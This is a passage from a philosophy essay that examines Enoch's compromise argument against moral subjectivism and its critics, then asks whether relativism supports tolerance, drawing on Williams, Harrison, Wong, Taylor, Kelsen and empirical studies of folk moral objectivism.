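5. But in some moral conflicts, such as the one over the animals, it is not wrong to insist.
6. So step 1 is false.

Enoch calls step 1 caricaturized subjectivism. *Robust realism*, a 2026 course handout on Enoch, notes that he concedes nobody holds this view, though it is almost exactly the blunt view that right and wrong are matters of individual taste. He also grants that Impartiality has exceptions, and he applies step 5 only where the disagreement itself gives you no reason to doubt your own judgement and insisting would not have seriously bad consequences.

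Steps 3 and 5 are moral claims, so Enoch is testing a theory of what moral judgements are by its moral results. He defended using this test on subjectivism, even though the theory contains no list of right and wrong acts, in an appendix to an earlier version of the argument, *How Objectivity Matters* (2010). There he calls a theory about morality neutral if adding it to a set of moral claims never yields a moral conclusion that did not already follow from them. Caricaturized subjectivism is not neutral in this sense. Impartiality alone implies nothing about painful experiments, but together with caricaturized subjectivism it implies that the researcher who objects to the experiments must compromise.

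### Extending the argument beyond the caricature

Most subjectivists think that moral judgements differ from a preference for tennis. On Blackburn's staircase, Ana's opposition to slavery is several steps above a dislike of coriander. Subjectivists can therefore reject step 2 by saying that moral attitudes are special and that people may stand firm on them. Enoch accepts that this lets them avoid step 4, but he objects that they cannot explain why these attitudes deserve special treatment and only repeat what everyone already knew, that cruelty is not like tennis.

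He illustrates what is missing with two people who think it wrong to eat beef but permissible to eat shrimp. One appeals directly to the intuition that cows count and shrimp do not. The other says that it is wrong to kill and eat creatures that can feel pain, and that cows can because they have a central nervous system, unlike shrimp. The second person has a better theory because it gives a reason for the distinction. Enoch thinks realists can give a similar reason for standing firm in moral conflicts, namely that a truth is at stake, as with the bomb.

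Against subtler theories, then, the argument is a challenge rather than a refutation. They must explain something that, according to Enoch, realists explain better, and a theory that does worse loses what he calls plausibility points. Some theories that tie morality to attitudes also escape the challenge, including those based on responses that all agents necessarily share and those based on the responses people would have if they were rational. Enoch is willing to call these objectivist because their standards do not vary with the people in the conflict. The argument therefore gives little support to his own view that moral facts lie outside the natural world. Moreso, who defends the objectivity of morality, also finds the arguments for that further view inconclusive.

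Enoch has a separate argument against expressivists. If our emotions ultimately explain why cruelty is wrong, and mine are no more important than yours, then I may not insist on mine. Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, replies that expressivists can reject the first premise, as Blackburn does. Sepielli, in his review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, also thinks that Enoch should not have targeted expressivists.

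### Conflicts in which nobody owes a compromise

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that conflicts of preference call for compromise as often as Enoch's argument requires. If you own two watches and want to keep both, and I have none and want both, you do not owe me one. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you need not mix some dog food into your sprouts. The friends with the free afternoon are unusual because each would rather do the other's activity together than her own alone.

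Enoch could limit Impartiality to cases like that of the two friends, in which people have good reason to coordinate. Manne and Sobel find the limited principle plausible, but they think it would let him conclude only that moral conflicts differ from a small class of preference conflicts. Moral conflicts might still resemble the conflict over the watches. The need to coordinate may also fully explain why the friends should compromise, since a friend who insists on tennis may lose the afternoon and some goodwill. Enoch tries to exclude this explanation by supposing that one friend can dictate what they do, or that the other is too forgetful to bear a grudge. But it is wrong to dictate to your friends or exploit their bad memories, whether or not Impartiality is true.

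A need to coordinate has the same effect on moral conflicts. Suppose two people can save a child only by acting together. They know two ways to do it, and each thinks a different one is slightly better morally. If they have tried and failed to persuade each other, they should toss a coin.

Alternatively, Enoch could say that every conflict of preference creates some pressure to compromise, although stronger considerations often outweigh it. He has told Manne and Sobel that he prefers this answer. They reply with a case in which nothing outweighs the pressure. Suppose I would like more stars in the sky, and you like it as it is. It is hard to believe that either of us has even a slight duty to become indifferent between the two skies.

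Manne and Sobel also object that Enoch compares unlike cases. He lets people stand firm in a factual dispute only when their belief is true and better justified than the other person's. The nearest equivalent for preferences is a case where one person is well informed and her preference reflects what she really wants, while the other is confused about his own wishes. There, too, the pressure to compromise seems weaker. Enoch replied that two contradictory beliefs can't both be correct, but two conflicting preferences can each reflect what the person holding them really wants. Manne and Sobel accept this, but they think that if Enoch can stipulate that one belief is better justified, they can stipulate that one preference is better informed.

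Enoch's main defence is that he does not need many cases. Mancuso quotes a reply to his critics, *In defense of Taking Morality Seriously* (2014), in which he allows that the contrast may survive "only in a small class of cases" but thinks it would still need explaining. Mancuso suspects that anyone who has to screen out so many complications will end up choosing cases to fit the explanation. She cites two counterexamples from Ralph Wedgwood. A member of an art-prize committee may hold out against colleagues if she has good reason to think their judgement is poor. And people who cannot agree on whether the law should ban fox hunting seem right to put it to a vote, although they all know that the result may be morally worse than some alternative. Enoch still defended the argument when he answered Mancuso in *Impartiality and Realism* (2018).

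The rescue and the fox-hunting vote show that people sometimes ought to compromise over moral questions, and the watches show that they often need not compromise over preferences. So whether a conflict is about morals or preferences tells you little about whether you may insist. But the researcher who wants to spare the animals still seems entitled to insist, and a subjectivist should be able to say why.

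### Whether importance explains when people may stand firm

Manne and Sobel propose that you may stand your ground when getting your way is particularly important, whatever the kind of disagreement. They test this explanation against Enoch's using pairs of cases. The stakes in each pair are about equal, but one conflict is moral and the other is not.

They pair the choice between a film and tennis with a choice about how to spend an afternoon volunteering. One friend wants to help a local film society, and the other wants to help a group that gives tennis lessons to troubled young people. The friends agree on all the facts and would enjoy both equally, but they disagree about how much moral value there is in helping struggling film-makers. This is a moral disagreement, yet insisting on one's own choice seems just as unreasonable as it did with the film and the tennis, and not much depends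 on who gets their way.

The next pair of cases concerns cruelty to dogs. In Enoch's version, two people have to choose a joint course of action, and one of them sees nothing wrong in causing dogs serious pain. In Manne and Sobel's version, your friend agrees that torturing a dog is seriously wrong and wants to do it for that reason, while you would rather play tennis. You and your friend have no moral disagreement, but of course you should not compromise by torturing the dog on alternate weekends. Some philosophers would deny that anyone could judge an act wrong and be drawn to it for that reason. Enoch cannot easily make this objection, since he holds that people can make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them.

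Their last pair of cases avoids that dispute. Jack and Jill, who are married and share their evening meals, have so far eaten no meat or fish. Jack wants to start eating shrimp. In one version, they agree that this would be permissible, but Jill finds shrimp disgusting. In the other, she finds shrimp delicious but thinks it wrong to eat them. Her preference is as strong as Jack's in both versions. Manne and Sobel think that she may refuse in both, because having a veto over what we eat is fairly important, and being able to eat everything we like is much less so. They add that sex is an especially clear case, because a refusal takes precedence even over an equally strong desire.

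Enoch describes a case that he thinks only his explanation fits. The only two doctors in a town are grieving, and neither wants to work. Each has a very important personal reason not to work, but they ought to share the shifts. Manne and Sobel answer that it is even more important for someone to treat the patients. If the two were hospital clowns, both might be entitled to stay at home.

The pairs are persuasive, and they answer the complaint that subjectivists make a special exception for morality, since the same rule covers shrimp and dogs. Subjectivists still have to say what importance is. Manne and Sobel mention that a caricatured subjectivist may have no notion of importance except importance *to* somebody. If that means how strongly somebody feels, an enthusiastic torturer's preference could outrank someone else's mild concern for dogs.

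Ana can avoid this by judging importance according to her own attitudes. She cares about what happens to the dog, not about the torturer's enjoyment. This fits her theory and does not rely on an outside standard. But it does not settle their conflict, because the torturer can also judge importance by his own attitudes and conclude that he may insist too.

### Attitudes whose job is to settle clashes of preference

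Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch’s Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, explain the contrast by what moral attitudes are for. They suggest that when we think an act is right, we think it takes proper account of what everybody involved wants and needs. The friend who insists on tennis fails to do this because she ignores someone else's preference. But the researcher who wants to spare the animals has already considered her colleague's wish to save money and concluded that it does not justify the pain. If she now tossed a coin, she would be treating her conclusion as one more wish to be weighed.

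They think expressivists can explain why people would have such attitudes. Moral attitudes help people cooperate, partly by guiding them when their preferences clash. People cooperate better if they do not insist on their own way over films and restaurants, so we should expect them to have a moral attitude in favour of even-handedness about such choices. Moral attitudes would be useless as guides if people treated them as lightly as the preferences they regulate. Speaker subjectivists can adapt this explanation by taking "wrong" to mean "breaks the standards of cooperation that the speaker endorses".

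Mancuso thinks this meets Enoch's challenge. Like the person who mentioned cows' nervous systems, a subjectivist who gives this account has a reason for the distinction as well as an intuition. Her explanation stops at the assumption that cooperation matters to people, but the realist's explanation also stops somewhere. Mancuso adds that Enoch's explanation is less simple than it looks. Enoch holds that moral facts have no effects and are quite unlike natural facts, so he has to explain why people should treat a moral dispute as they treat a dispute about a route.

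The weak point of this explanation is the phrase "proper account". A slave code also guided people when their preferences clashed, and it helped slaveholders cooperate. It did so by giving the wishes of enslaved people almost no weight. Its defenders thought they had taken proper account of everyone, so they too would have refused to treat their view as one preference among others. Björnsson and Francén Olinder can explain why people on both sides of a moral conflict refuse to settle it by tossing a coin, but Ana must use her own attitudes to judge which side has given people's interests the right weight.

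Sinclair relies on the psychology of moral attitudes instead of their function. He describes what he calls serious negotiating concerns, which people endorse on reflection, resist giving up, regard as very important and hope to bring others to share. An environmentalist may feel this way about wilderness. Sinclair argues that people may stand firm on such concerns even when no fact is at stake. He imagines two nations that both claim a small island in the river between them. The island is central to each nation's story of itself, and there is no truth about which has the better claim. He thinks neither nation has to settle the dispute with a coin toss. If they keep arguing, they may even find a better solution, such as a change in international law that lets them share sovereignty.

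Sinclair applies this to the animals and accepts that *both* parties may refuse to compromise. Most people would not say that about someone who insists on the right to hurt dogs. The problem is worse with slavery, since many planters built their idea of themselves and their society on it and would have met all of Sinclair's conditions. On his account, people may refuse to compromise on whatever they care about most. If Ana wants to say that she may refuse and the planter may not, she has to look at what each of them is refusing to give up.

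### What it takes to be impartial

Enoch describes the conflict over the dog as one between two people, but Sepielli points out that the dog is involved too. One person would like to torture it, the other would like to look for its owner, and the dog has an extremely strong interest in escaping torture. Weighing all three even-handedly would favour the dog, so someone who refuses to compromise for the dog's sake is being impartial.

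Enoch argues, in reply to a similar suggestion by Stephen Finlay, that if we count everybody's preferences, the torturer's wish becomes a reason to torture the dog, even though other reasons outweigh it. Enoch thinks the wish is no reason at all. Sepielli answers that everyone can matter even if some of their preferences don't. Many philosophers already give little or no weight to what they call offensive tastes, such as pleasure in other people's pain. Ana can say this too, but she will be using her own standards to decide which tastes are offensive.

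Mancuso mentions a more basic objection by Emad Atiq, who thinks that Enoch wrongly builds a willingness to set aside your own desires into the idea of impartiality. On the alternative account, impartiality depends on the content of the desire that moves you. You act impartially if you want people to fare well for their own sake, and your desire does not depend on who they are or on morally arbitrary features such as their sex or skin colour. Ana wants nobody to own anybody. Although the desire is hers, it does not favour her, and she would not become more impartial by tossing a coin to settle her disagreement with a man who wants particular people to work for him unpaid.

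This seems closer than Enoch's principle to what people usually mean by impartiality. We call a judge impartial if she would rule the same way for a stranger as for a friend, not if she is willing to compromise with the losing side. A defender of slavery could object that race is not an arbitrary feature. Atiq's account cannot refute him without a moral view about which features are arbitrary, and a subjectivist has to supply that view from her own attitudes.

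### Whether subjectivists have to accept Impartiality

Impartiality is itself a moral principle. On a subjectivist theory, people accept it because of their attitudes, and nothing in the theory requires them to have those attitudes. If Enoch's critics think a subjectivist is bound by Impartiality whatever she feels, they are asking her to accept an objective duty, and she denies that such duties exist.

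*Subjectivism and moral authority*, whose writer feels that subjectivism leaves something out, compares a clash of tastes to a fight between two machines, one built to make paperclips and the other to make staples. Each tries to impose its will on the other, and the universe "isn’t 'rooting' for either" of them. But if subjectivism is true, the machines also have no duty to compromise by making equal numbers of paperclips and staples.

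Sepielli credits Devlin Russell with the simplest reply a subjectivist can give, which is that she wants to compromise about restaurants but not about torture. Sepielli observes that this explanation sounds feeble only to people who have already rejected simple subjectivism. *Robust realism* raises a related doubt about step 5. The claim that we may insist in moral conflicts is itself a moral judgement, so a determined anti-realist might give it up. Few subjectivists will want to do that, and they do not need to if they can limit step 3 instead.

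The phrase "on a par" in step 1 is ambiguous. It could mean that moral judgements and a liking for tennis are psychologically the same sort of thing. A blunt subjectivist accepts this, but it does not follow that everyone should give the two equal weight. It could also mean that the two deserve equal weight. Impartiality then applies, but step 1 becomes a moral claim that a subjectivist can reject, just as she can deny that Hitler's opinions are as good as hers.

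Enoch's argument still works against some people who call themselves subjectivists. Suppose Ana would give way over the film because she believes that no preference matters more than any other. That belief covers the slaveholder's preference as well as her friend's, so she must either compromise with him or give the belief up. If she would instead give way because she is fond of her friend and wants a pleasant afternoon, she has no reason to give way to the slaveholder too. People who say "it's all just preference, so who are we to insist?" usually believe that no preference matters more than any other, without noticing that this is a moral belief.

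### Half a freedom

Suppose Ana and the slaveholder have to agree on how a woman he owns will live. Ana wants her to be free, he wants to keep her, and someone proposes that he own her for half of each week. If their conflict were like the one over the film, this would be an ideal compromise. Nearly everyone would find it grotesque, and Enoch would count that reaction against the idea that Ana and the slaveholder merely have different preferences.

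The replies to Enoch give Ana several grounds for refusing to compromise, all of which rest on her own attitudes. She and the slaveholder have no shared project that both would rather pursue than give up, and he is closer to someone who wants you to eat dog food than to a friend who wants to see a film. The proposed compromise also leaves out the woman, who has far more at stake than either of them. Ana has already considered the unpaid labour the slaveholder would lose and decided that it does not justify owning anyone.

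She may still accept part of what she wants. Pennsylvania's Gradual Abolition Act of 1780 freed nobody who was already enslaved, and it made children born afterwards to enslaved mothers serve until they were 28. An abolitionist could vote for it because the alternative was lifelong slavery for those children too. She would not be admitting that their masters had a right to the 28 years, any more than a family that pays a ransom admits that the kidnapper has earned it. Enoch can agree, since he accepts that refusing to compromise sometimes does too much harm. He and Ana both reject the idea that the abolitionist owes the slaveholder a compromise for the sake of fairness.

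### Civil unions

A civil union gives a couple some or all of the legal rights of marriage under another name. When American states began to debate same-sex marriage, many people saw civil unions as the natural compromise. Ana and Ben live under one marriage law, so they have to coordinate in a way that Ana and the owner of the watches do not. This makes their conflict a much better candidate for Impartiality than the one over slavery.

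Whether a civil union would be a fair compromise depends on what Ana and Ben each want. Suppose Ana mainly wants couples to be able to inherit from each other and make each other's medical decisions, while Ben mainly wants to keep the word "marriage" for a man and a woman. Then each can have what matters most to them, and insisting on the rest would be petty. But suppose Ana wants the law to treat same-sex couples as the equals of other couples. Then a separate status with a separate name would write into law the distinction she objects to, rather than give her half of what she wants. Ben may have a similar objection. If he thinks the state should not endorse same-sex relationships at all, a civil union gives up nearly everything he cares about except the word "marriage".

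Ana and Ben have no neutral midpoint, because a full civil union would give Ana all the legal rights of marriage but may give her none of the equal standing. An arrangement halfway between their positions could also fail to be even-handed, since Ben's marriage would keep its name and only same-sex couples would have to accept a substitute. The state could avoid this by offering civil unions to everybody and leaving marriage to churches and other private bodies. That would treat all couples alike, but Ana and Ben might both dislike it more than losing the argument.

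Enoch's realism gives Ana and Ben little practical help here. If there is a moral truth about same-sex marriage, whichever of them has better grounds for believing it may be entitled to refuse a civil union, but each will think this describes them. Manne and Sobel's test has much the same problem, since Ana and Ben disagree about how important the name is and to whom.

They might do better to treat the question like fox hunting and accept a vote, with each of them free to reopen it later. Vermont introduced civil unions in 2000 and opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2009, so people who had accepted civil unions as second best could still win marriage later. Ana could accept a vote on marriage and still refuse to let free citizens vote on whether to keep other people enslaved. Her opposition is moral in both cases, but she is readier to risk losing the vote on marriage because a couple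 with a civil union can live together and try again, while an enslaved person who loses the vote has to go back to her owner.

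## Whether seeing morality as taste leads to tolerance

People who regard morality as a matter of taste often draw a simpler lesson than compromise, which is that we should leave each other alone. Their argument usually runs:

1. No moral view is objectively better than any other.
2. So nobody may impose their moral view on anyone else.

If this worked, subjectivists would get a rule against coercion directly from their theory. The rule would forbid the slaveholder to impose his views on the people he owns, but it would also forbid Ana to impose hers on him.

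To tolerate something here means to reject it morally but not interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from indifference. Ben tolerates same-sex weddings if he thinks they are wrong and does nothing to stop them. A guest enjoying the wedding isn't tolerating it, because he doesn't object to it.

### From "right for them" to "leave them alone"

In *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 introduction to ethics, Bernard Williams called a popular version of relativism "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". This version claims that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", which it takes to mean, roughly, that a practice helps the society to function. It concludes that people in one society are wrong to condemn the values of another or interfere with them. But this conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies whatever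 a society's own values are, which the first claim rules out.

Williams thought some British colonial administrators in West Africa had reasoned in this way, perhaps with good results. An official begins by saying that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti. He comes to take this to mean "human sacrifice was right among the Ashanti", and then "human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right", and concludes that outsiders had no business stopping it. Under the theory, he can say only that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for British society, meaning useful to it. He does not mean that, and it may not have been true.

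The same thing happens when the theory is about individuals. Premise 1 doesn't require anyone to disapprove of imposing values, so a subjectivist who thinks everybody must disapprove of it has added a standard without acknowledging it.

Williams added that people also disagree about what attitude to take to other moralities. The Aztec temples horrified even Cortez's soldiers, who were not squeamish, and he thought it absurd to dismiss their horror as parochial. He answered the objection that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico by comparing them to a burglar who finds the householder trying to murder somebody. The burglar, he said, is not obliged to stand by just because he is trespassing. Williams accepted that many people have interfered with other societies when they should not have, often more brutally than the practices they were trying to stop. But he argued that the nature of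 morality cannot settle in advance whether people should interfere.

### Deciding who decides

Geoffrey Harrison reached a similar conclusion in *Relativism and Tolerance* (1976) by distinguishing people who observe moral systems from people who take part in them. Harrison treats relativism as an observer's theory about moralities. Someone who recommends tolerance or a crusade is taking part in a morality, so a relativist who recommends either is no longer only an observer. Ressler considers this the clearest analysis of the subject in *Relativism and Tolerance Revisited* (2008).

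Harrison thought people miss this because "one moral system is as good as another" has two meanings. An observer may mean that the systems are equally consistent, or that nobody can deduce either from the facts. Neither claim is a reason to tolerate anything. If the speaker means that the systems are *morally* as good as each other, he is making a moral judgement, and an awkward one, because anyone who adopts a morality has to reject the parts of other moralities that conflict with it.

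Harrison's main example is a doctor whose patient, a child, needs a blood transfusion that the parents oppose on religious grounds. Harrison argues that the doctor can't avoid the moral question by letting the parents decide, because who should decide is part of the question of what to do. A doctor who defers to the parents has judged that their wishes should prevail over his own view of what the child needs.

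American politicians faced the same choice over slavery. In the 1850s Senator Stephen Douglas wanted the settlers of each western territory to decide whether to allow it, and he said he did not care which way they voted. His position was not neutral, because the people whom white settlers might own had no say in the decision.

Harrison assumed that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone, which some philosophers deny. Ressler therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone who sees rival moral systems as equals must respond in a way that reflects their equality. Even then, tolerance is only one possible response. She could think equally well of all the systems and tolerate them, or think equally badly of them all, including her own, and become apathetic or contemptuous. She could also treat them as evenly matched competitors, just as an athlete may respect a rival as an equal,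 and even as a friend, and still try to crush him.

The word "impose" causes a further confusion, according to Tilley (1994) in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*. "We can't impose our morality on other cultures" may mean that we cannot truly say their members have the same obligations as we do, that we must not force them to meet our moral demands, or that we must not harm innocent people because of our moral beliefs. A relativist of the kind Tilley discusses, who judges people by the norms of their own society, is committed at most to the first claim, but tolerance requires us to refrain from force and harm.

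Tilley illustrates the gap with the Crimean Tatars, who raided Russian and Cossack lands in the seventeenth century and sold their captives as slaves. They thought this was morally permissible, and some may have thought it was a duty. A Tatar who became a relativist could agree that Russians had no duty to go raiding and still go raiding himself without contradiction.

Tilley also defends relativists against a standard objection that their theory makes intolerance right wherever it is customary. That would follow if they held that an act is right if and only if it is customary in the agent's society. But they may hold only that an act must be customary to be right, so the Tatars' raids could be both customary and wrong. This weaker theory escapes the objection, but it does not imply tolerance either, since it does not cover what outsiders may do.

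### Adding a principle about interference

If relativism alone does not lead to tolerance, it might do so together with a moral principle. David Wong tried this in *Moral Relativity* (1984) with what he called the justification principle, which he derived from Kant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with two societies, one that recognises a right to free speech and another that restricts its press for the good of the community. The argument is roughly:

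1. We should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them, supposing they were rational and well informed.
2. If relativism is true, our case for a free press may rest on values that have no authority for the other society.
3. In that case neither logic nor facts would give its members a reason to accept our justification.
4. So we should not interfere.

Unlike the popular argument, this one has an openly moral premise. Relativism makes the premise apply to more cases, because it implies that some people could reject our justification without making a mistake.

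Wong's argument works only for people who accept the justification principle. The principle comes from Kant, who was not a relativist, and someone who adopts relativism may wonder why she should keep it, though Wong thought she might have other grounds. It is also unclear how much relativism contributes to the argument. Thomas Bennigson, whose criticisms Ressler reports, recognised that moral disagreement alone might play the same role. A realist who accepts the justification principle, and doubts that she could ever justify her interference to the other society, may also have to leave that society alone.

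The principle looks disastrous when applied to slavery, because it would forbid Ana to interfere with a slaveholder as coherent as Gibbard's Caligula, who would have no reason to accept her case for freeing anyone. But the slaveholder breaks the principle himself, since he interferes every day with the people he owns and cannot justify this to them. Whether Ana may then use force depends on whether the principle has an exception for stopping people who break it. The rough statement above has none, but most people attracted to the principle would surely want one. The slaveholder can still reject the principle altogether, and a subjectivist cannot say that he is bound by it anyway.

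Bennigson preferred to start from agent relativism, on which a contented slaveholder does nothing wrong, and to add principles that people already hold about when they may interfere with others. One such principle might be that we should use force only against people who are acting wrongly. Tolerance then follows directly, even of the slaveholder. But on agent relativism, whether Ana acts wrongly by interfering depends on her own standards. If they allow her to break the slaveholder's locks, she does nothing wrong by breaking them, and the added principle restrains her only if she holds it. Ressler doubts that Bennigson avoids the difficulty he found in Wong, that the case for tolerance seems to rest mostly on the added principles.

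In later work Wong argued that every adequate morality must include what he calls accommodation. People who accept it try to keep peaceful relations with those they disagree with, learn from them and compromise with them. His reason is that one function of morality is to help people cooperate and that some serious moral disagreement is inevitable. This is a more promising defence of tolerance, but it rests on the part of his theory that is not relativist, a limit that he thinks applies to all moralities.

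### Relativists who interfere

Kenneth Taylor, who co-hosted a philosophy programme on American radio, thought that relativists need not be tolerant. In Philosophy Talk's *How to be a Relativist*, he distinguishes being *bound* by a norm from being *held* to it. On his view, a norm binds Joe only if Joe would endorse it after a kind of ideal reflection, and another person, Pam, might reflect equally well and endorse different norms. Holding Joe to a norm means criticising him for breaking it, or in some cases punishing or coercing him.

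Suppose Pam endorses a ban on slavery as a norm for everyone, and Joe would endorse slavery however long he reflected. On a relativist view, the ban does not bind Joe. Tolerant relativists conclude that Pam is not entitled to hold him to it. Intolerant relativists, including Taylor, think her own norms entitle her to do so. Taylor adds that Joe's norms may likewise entitle him to resist her, which he regards as a deep problem of human life that no theory should hide. In a longer paper, *How to be a relativist*, he concedes that many of the usual objections to relativism succeed against the tolerant kind.

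"Nobody is entitled to hold others to norms that do not bind them" is itself a norm, and on Taylor's account it binds only people who would endorse it on reflection. An abolitionist would not endorse it, so it does not bind her. A tolerant relativist who thinks it binds her anyway makes the same mistake as Williams's colonial official, who treats tolerance as binding on everyone while holding that right and wrong are relative.

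Taylor's own position is consistent, but the word "entitled" suggests more than it means here. When a court rules that a tenant is entitled to stay in her flat, the landlord has to respect the ruling. Taylor acknowledges that Pam's entitlement creates no such duty for Joe. It means only that her own norms permit her to stop him. She can therefore act without contradicting her theory, but the slaveholder who fights back may have exactly the same sort of entitlement.

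Joyce argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that relativism supports intolerance as well as it supports tolerance, and he gives two examples. Most of us are glad to let other adults choose their own clothes. If I share this attitude, individualist relativism makes it true, relative to me, that they may. If I hate seeing people choose their own clothes, it supports my hatred just as well. When someone tells me to be more tolerant because relativism is true, I can answer that my perspective happens to be an intolerant one. The second example is indifference to Nazi genocide, a kind of tolerance that most of us think terrible. Relativism supports a relativist who believes that outsiders must stop the killing as much as it supports one who is indifferent. So people who embrace relativism because they hope it will spread tolerance are mistaken, as are those who reject it because they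 fear it will.

Critics sometimes reply that a subjectivist is being arbitrary when she acts on her own preferences against someone else's. travistalks answers that if "arbitrary" means only that no objective fact backs an attitude, tolerance is as arbitrary as intolerance. On this account, what a subjectivist tolerates depends on what she wants from other people, not on her theory of morality.

### Kelsen and Mussolini

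Between the wars, a democrat and a dictator each appealed to relativism. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who helped draft his country's 1920 constitution, argued in *On the Essence and Value of Democracy* (1929) that democracy presupposes relativism. People who think absolute truth is beyond human knowledge have to regard their opponents' opinions as at least possible, so they should let opponents speak, organise and try to become the majority. Kelsen ended the book with Pontius Pilate, who asks "What is truth?" and then lets the crowd choose between Jesus and Barabbas. Believers might see this as an argument against voting, but Kelsen wrote that he would accept it only from people as sure of their political truth as Jesus was of his. The Nazis removed Kelsen from his professorship in Cologne in 1933.

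Benito Mussolini had already drawn the opposite lesson in 1921, the year before he took power in Italy. In a passage that Tilley quotes, he says that nothing is more relativistic than fascism. He reasons that because all ideologies have equal value, "everybody has the right to create for himself his own ideology" and to try to enforce it with all the energy he has.

Neither man's conclusion follows from relativism. Mussolini infers a right to enforce an ideology from the absence of any objective right, the same mistake the colonial official makes in defending the opposite policy. Kelsen's argument is better, but its main premise concerns ignorance. If I cannot know which opinion is correct, I might suppress the correct one. Ressler points out that not knowing which view is correct is different from believing that several are, and a realist who doubts her own judgement can use Kelsen's argument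 unchanged. A subjectivist has less use for it. Ana may wonder whether she has the facts right, but once she is sure of them, she has no reason to fear that the slaveholder has discovered a moral truth she has missed.

Kelsen seems to have seen that his conclusion needed something more. In his 1952 farewell lecture at Berkeley, *What Is Justice?*, he said that he could not tell his audience what absolute justice was, only what justice was to him. "My" justice, he concluded, was the justice of freedom, peace, democracy and tolerance. He was stating his own values, which is all his theory allowed.

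### How objective people think morality is

Relativism could still make people more tolerant, even if it gives them no reason to be. Westermarck wrote in 1932 that if people realised morality has no absolute standard, they would perhaps become more tolerant and more critical in their judgements. W. T. Stace answered in 1937 that people who thought every moral standard as good as any other would also tolerate widow-burning, human sacrifice and slavery. Neither had any data, and as late as 1994 Tilley dismissed as armchair psychology the idea that relativists are more tolerant.

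Psychologists have since tried to test this claim, which requires measuring how objective people think morality is. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley devised the most influential method in *The Psychology of Meta-Ethics* (2008). They told each participant that someone else had rejected a moral statement the participant accepted, such as that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Participants could answer that the other person was surely mistaken, that perhaps neither was mistaken, that they might be mistaken themselves, or something else. In another task, they said whether each statement was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude".

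Goodwin and Darley concluded that people see a strong objective element in their core ethical beliefs. Pölzler and Wright (2019) point out in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* that the numbers are less one-sided. Goodwin and Darley themselves classed almost 30% of the answers about disagreement, and almost half of those about truth, as subjectivist. Most participants treated the claim about bank robbery as objective, but most did not treat a claim about stem cell research that way.

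Wright and colleagues, who found the contrast between bank robbery and abortion, repeated the tasks in 2013 and 2014 and let participants decide which statements were moral. Among the statements that most participants called moral, the share of people who treated a statement as objective ranged from 5% to 85%. Wright calls this pattern metaethical pluralism, meaning that the same person is an objectivist about some moral questions but not others.

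More recent studies suggest that people lean away from objectivism. In the research that became *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright explained the main philosophical positions to participants and asked them to choose. Participants rejected realism in at least 87% of their choices, but because realism was one of several options, people choosing at random would also have rejected it most of the time. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* tested whether people are objectivists without realising it by timing how quickly they sorted words into categories. The results also suggested that people lean away from objectivism.

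These answers are hard to interpret. Goodwin and Darley counted "I might be mistaken" as a subjectivist answer, but a modest realist would say it too. They counted "The other person is surely mistaken" as objectivist, although a cultural relativist can say it about a neighbour who breaks the norms they share. Pölzler and Wright note that someone who answers "true" may just be agreeing with the statement. They also suspect that many people have no settled view about objectivity and pick whichever answer sounds most reasonable.

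Their review gives no figure for same-sex marriage, but it reports that participants became more objectivist about a moral claim when researchers raised their estimates of how many others agreed with it. If the pattern holds for marriage, rising public support may have made Ana's side more confident that its view is objectively correct. Someone who argued for gay rights in the 1990s by saying that nobody's morality is better than anyone else's might now find that argument less appealing.

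### Whether objectivists are less tolerant

Several studies have found that people who regard morality as objective are less tolerant. In *Relativism or Tolerance?*, Lauren Collier-Spruel and colleagues (2019) treated relativism and tolerance as separate personality traits, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they found some correlation between them. Wright's team found that people who treat an issue as objective are less tolerant of those who disagree with them about it, and less comfortable around them. Pölzler and Wright list this among the most stable findings in the field. The replications they cite were by Wright and her colleagues, so results from other groups are especially useful.

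*The dual nature of partisan prejudice* (Viciana, Hannikainen and Gaitán Torres, 2019) is one of the best studies of whether seeing morality as taste leads to tolerance. The researchers surveyed 1,051 Spanish adults from a representative panel and registered their predictions in advance. Participants gave their opinions on sixteen divisive statements, for example that abortion is immoral, and then said whether two people who disagreed about each statement could both be right. To measure prejudice, the researchers asked how much participants would like a supporter of their favourite or least favourite party as a neighbour, boss, child's teacher or in-law.

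| What predicted prejudice | Standardised effect | Share of the variation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying with one's own party | 0.31 | 12% |
| Disagreeing with the other party over moral issues | 0.28 | 10% |
| Treating moral issues as objective | 0.10 | 2.5% |

An effect of 0.10 means that someone one standard deviation more objectivist was, other things being equal, about a tenth of a standard deviation more prejudiced. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too small to notice in a conversation. The issue people disagreed about and the party they belonged to mattered about three times as much.

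Viciana and colleagues also found strong evidence that the gap between objectivists and relativists was about the same however much they disagreed with the other party. If objectivists avoid their opponents because they think them mistaken about the truth, the gap should widen as disagreement grows. The link may therefore depend less on what objectivism implies than on the sort of person who accepts it.

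Participants also answered the questions as they thought a typical supporter of their least favourite party would. On average, they gave the objectivist answer to 55% of the statements when answering for themselves and 71% when answering for their opponents. Ana and Ben may likewise see each other as more objectivist than themselves when each accuses the other of dogmatism.

Linda Skitka and colleagues study something different, moral conviction, which is how far a person's position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs. In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue wanted more social distance from those who disagreed and chose to sit farther from them. This held even after accounting for other aspects of how strongly people held their opinions. Groups divided over such an issue showed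 less goodwill and found it harder to agree even on a procedure for settling it. Enoch's critics suggested that people who cannot agree about fox hunting should vote on it, but these results help explain why they may not agree to vote.

None of this counts against subjectivists in particular. Ana can tell Skitka that her opposition to slavery reflects her deepest moral beliefs and also hold that moral beliefs rest on attitudes. Blackburn would predict roughly what Skitka found for attitudes near the top of his staircase, whether or not people think morality is objective.

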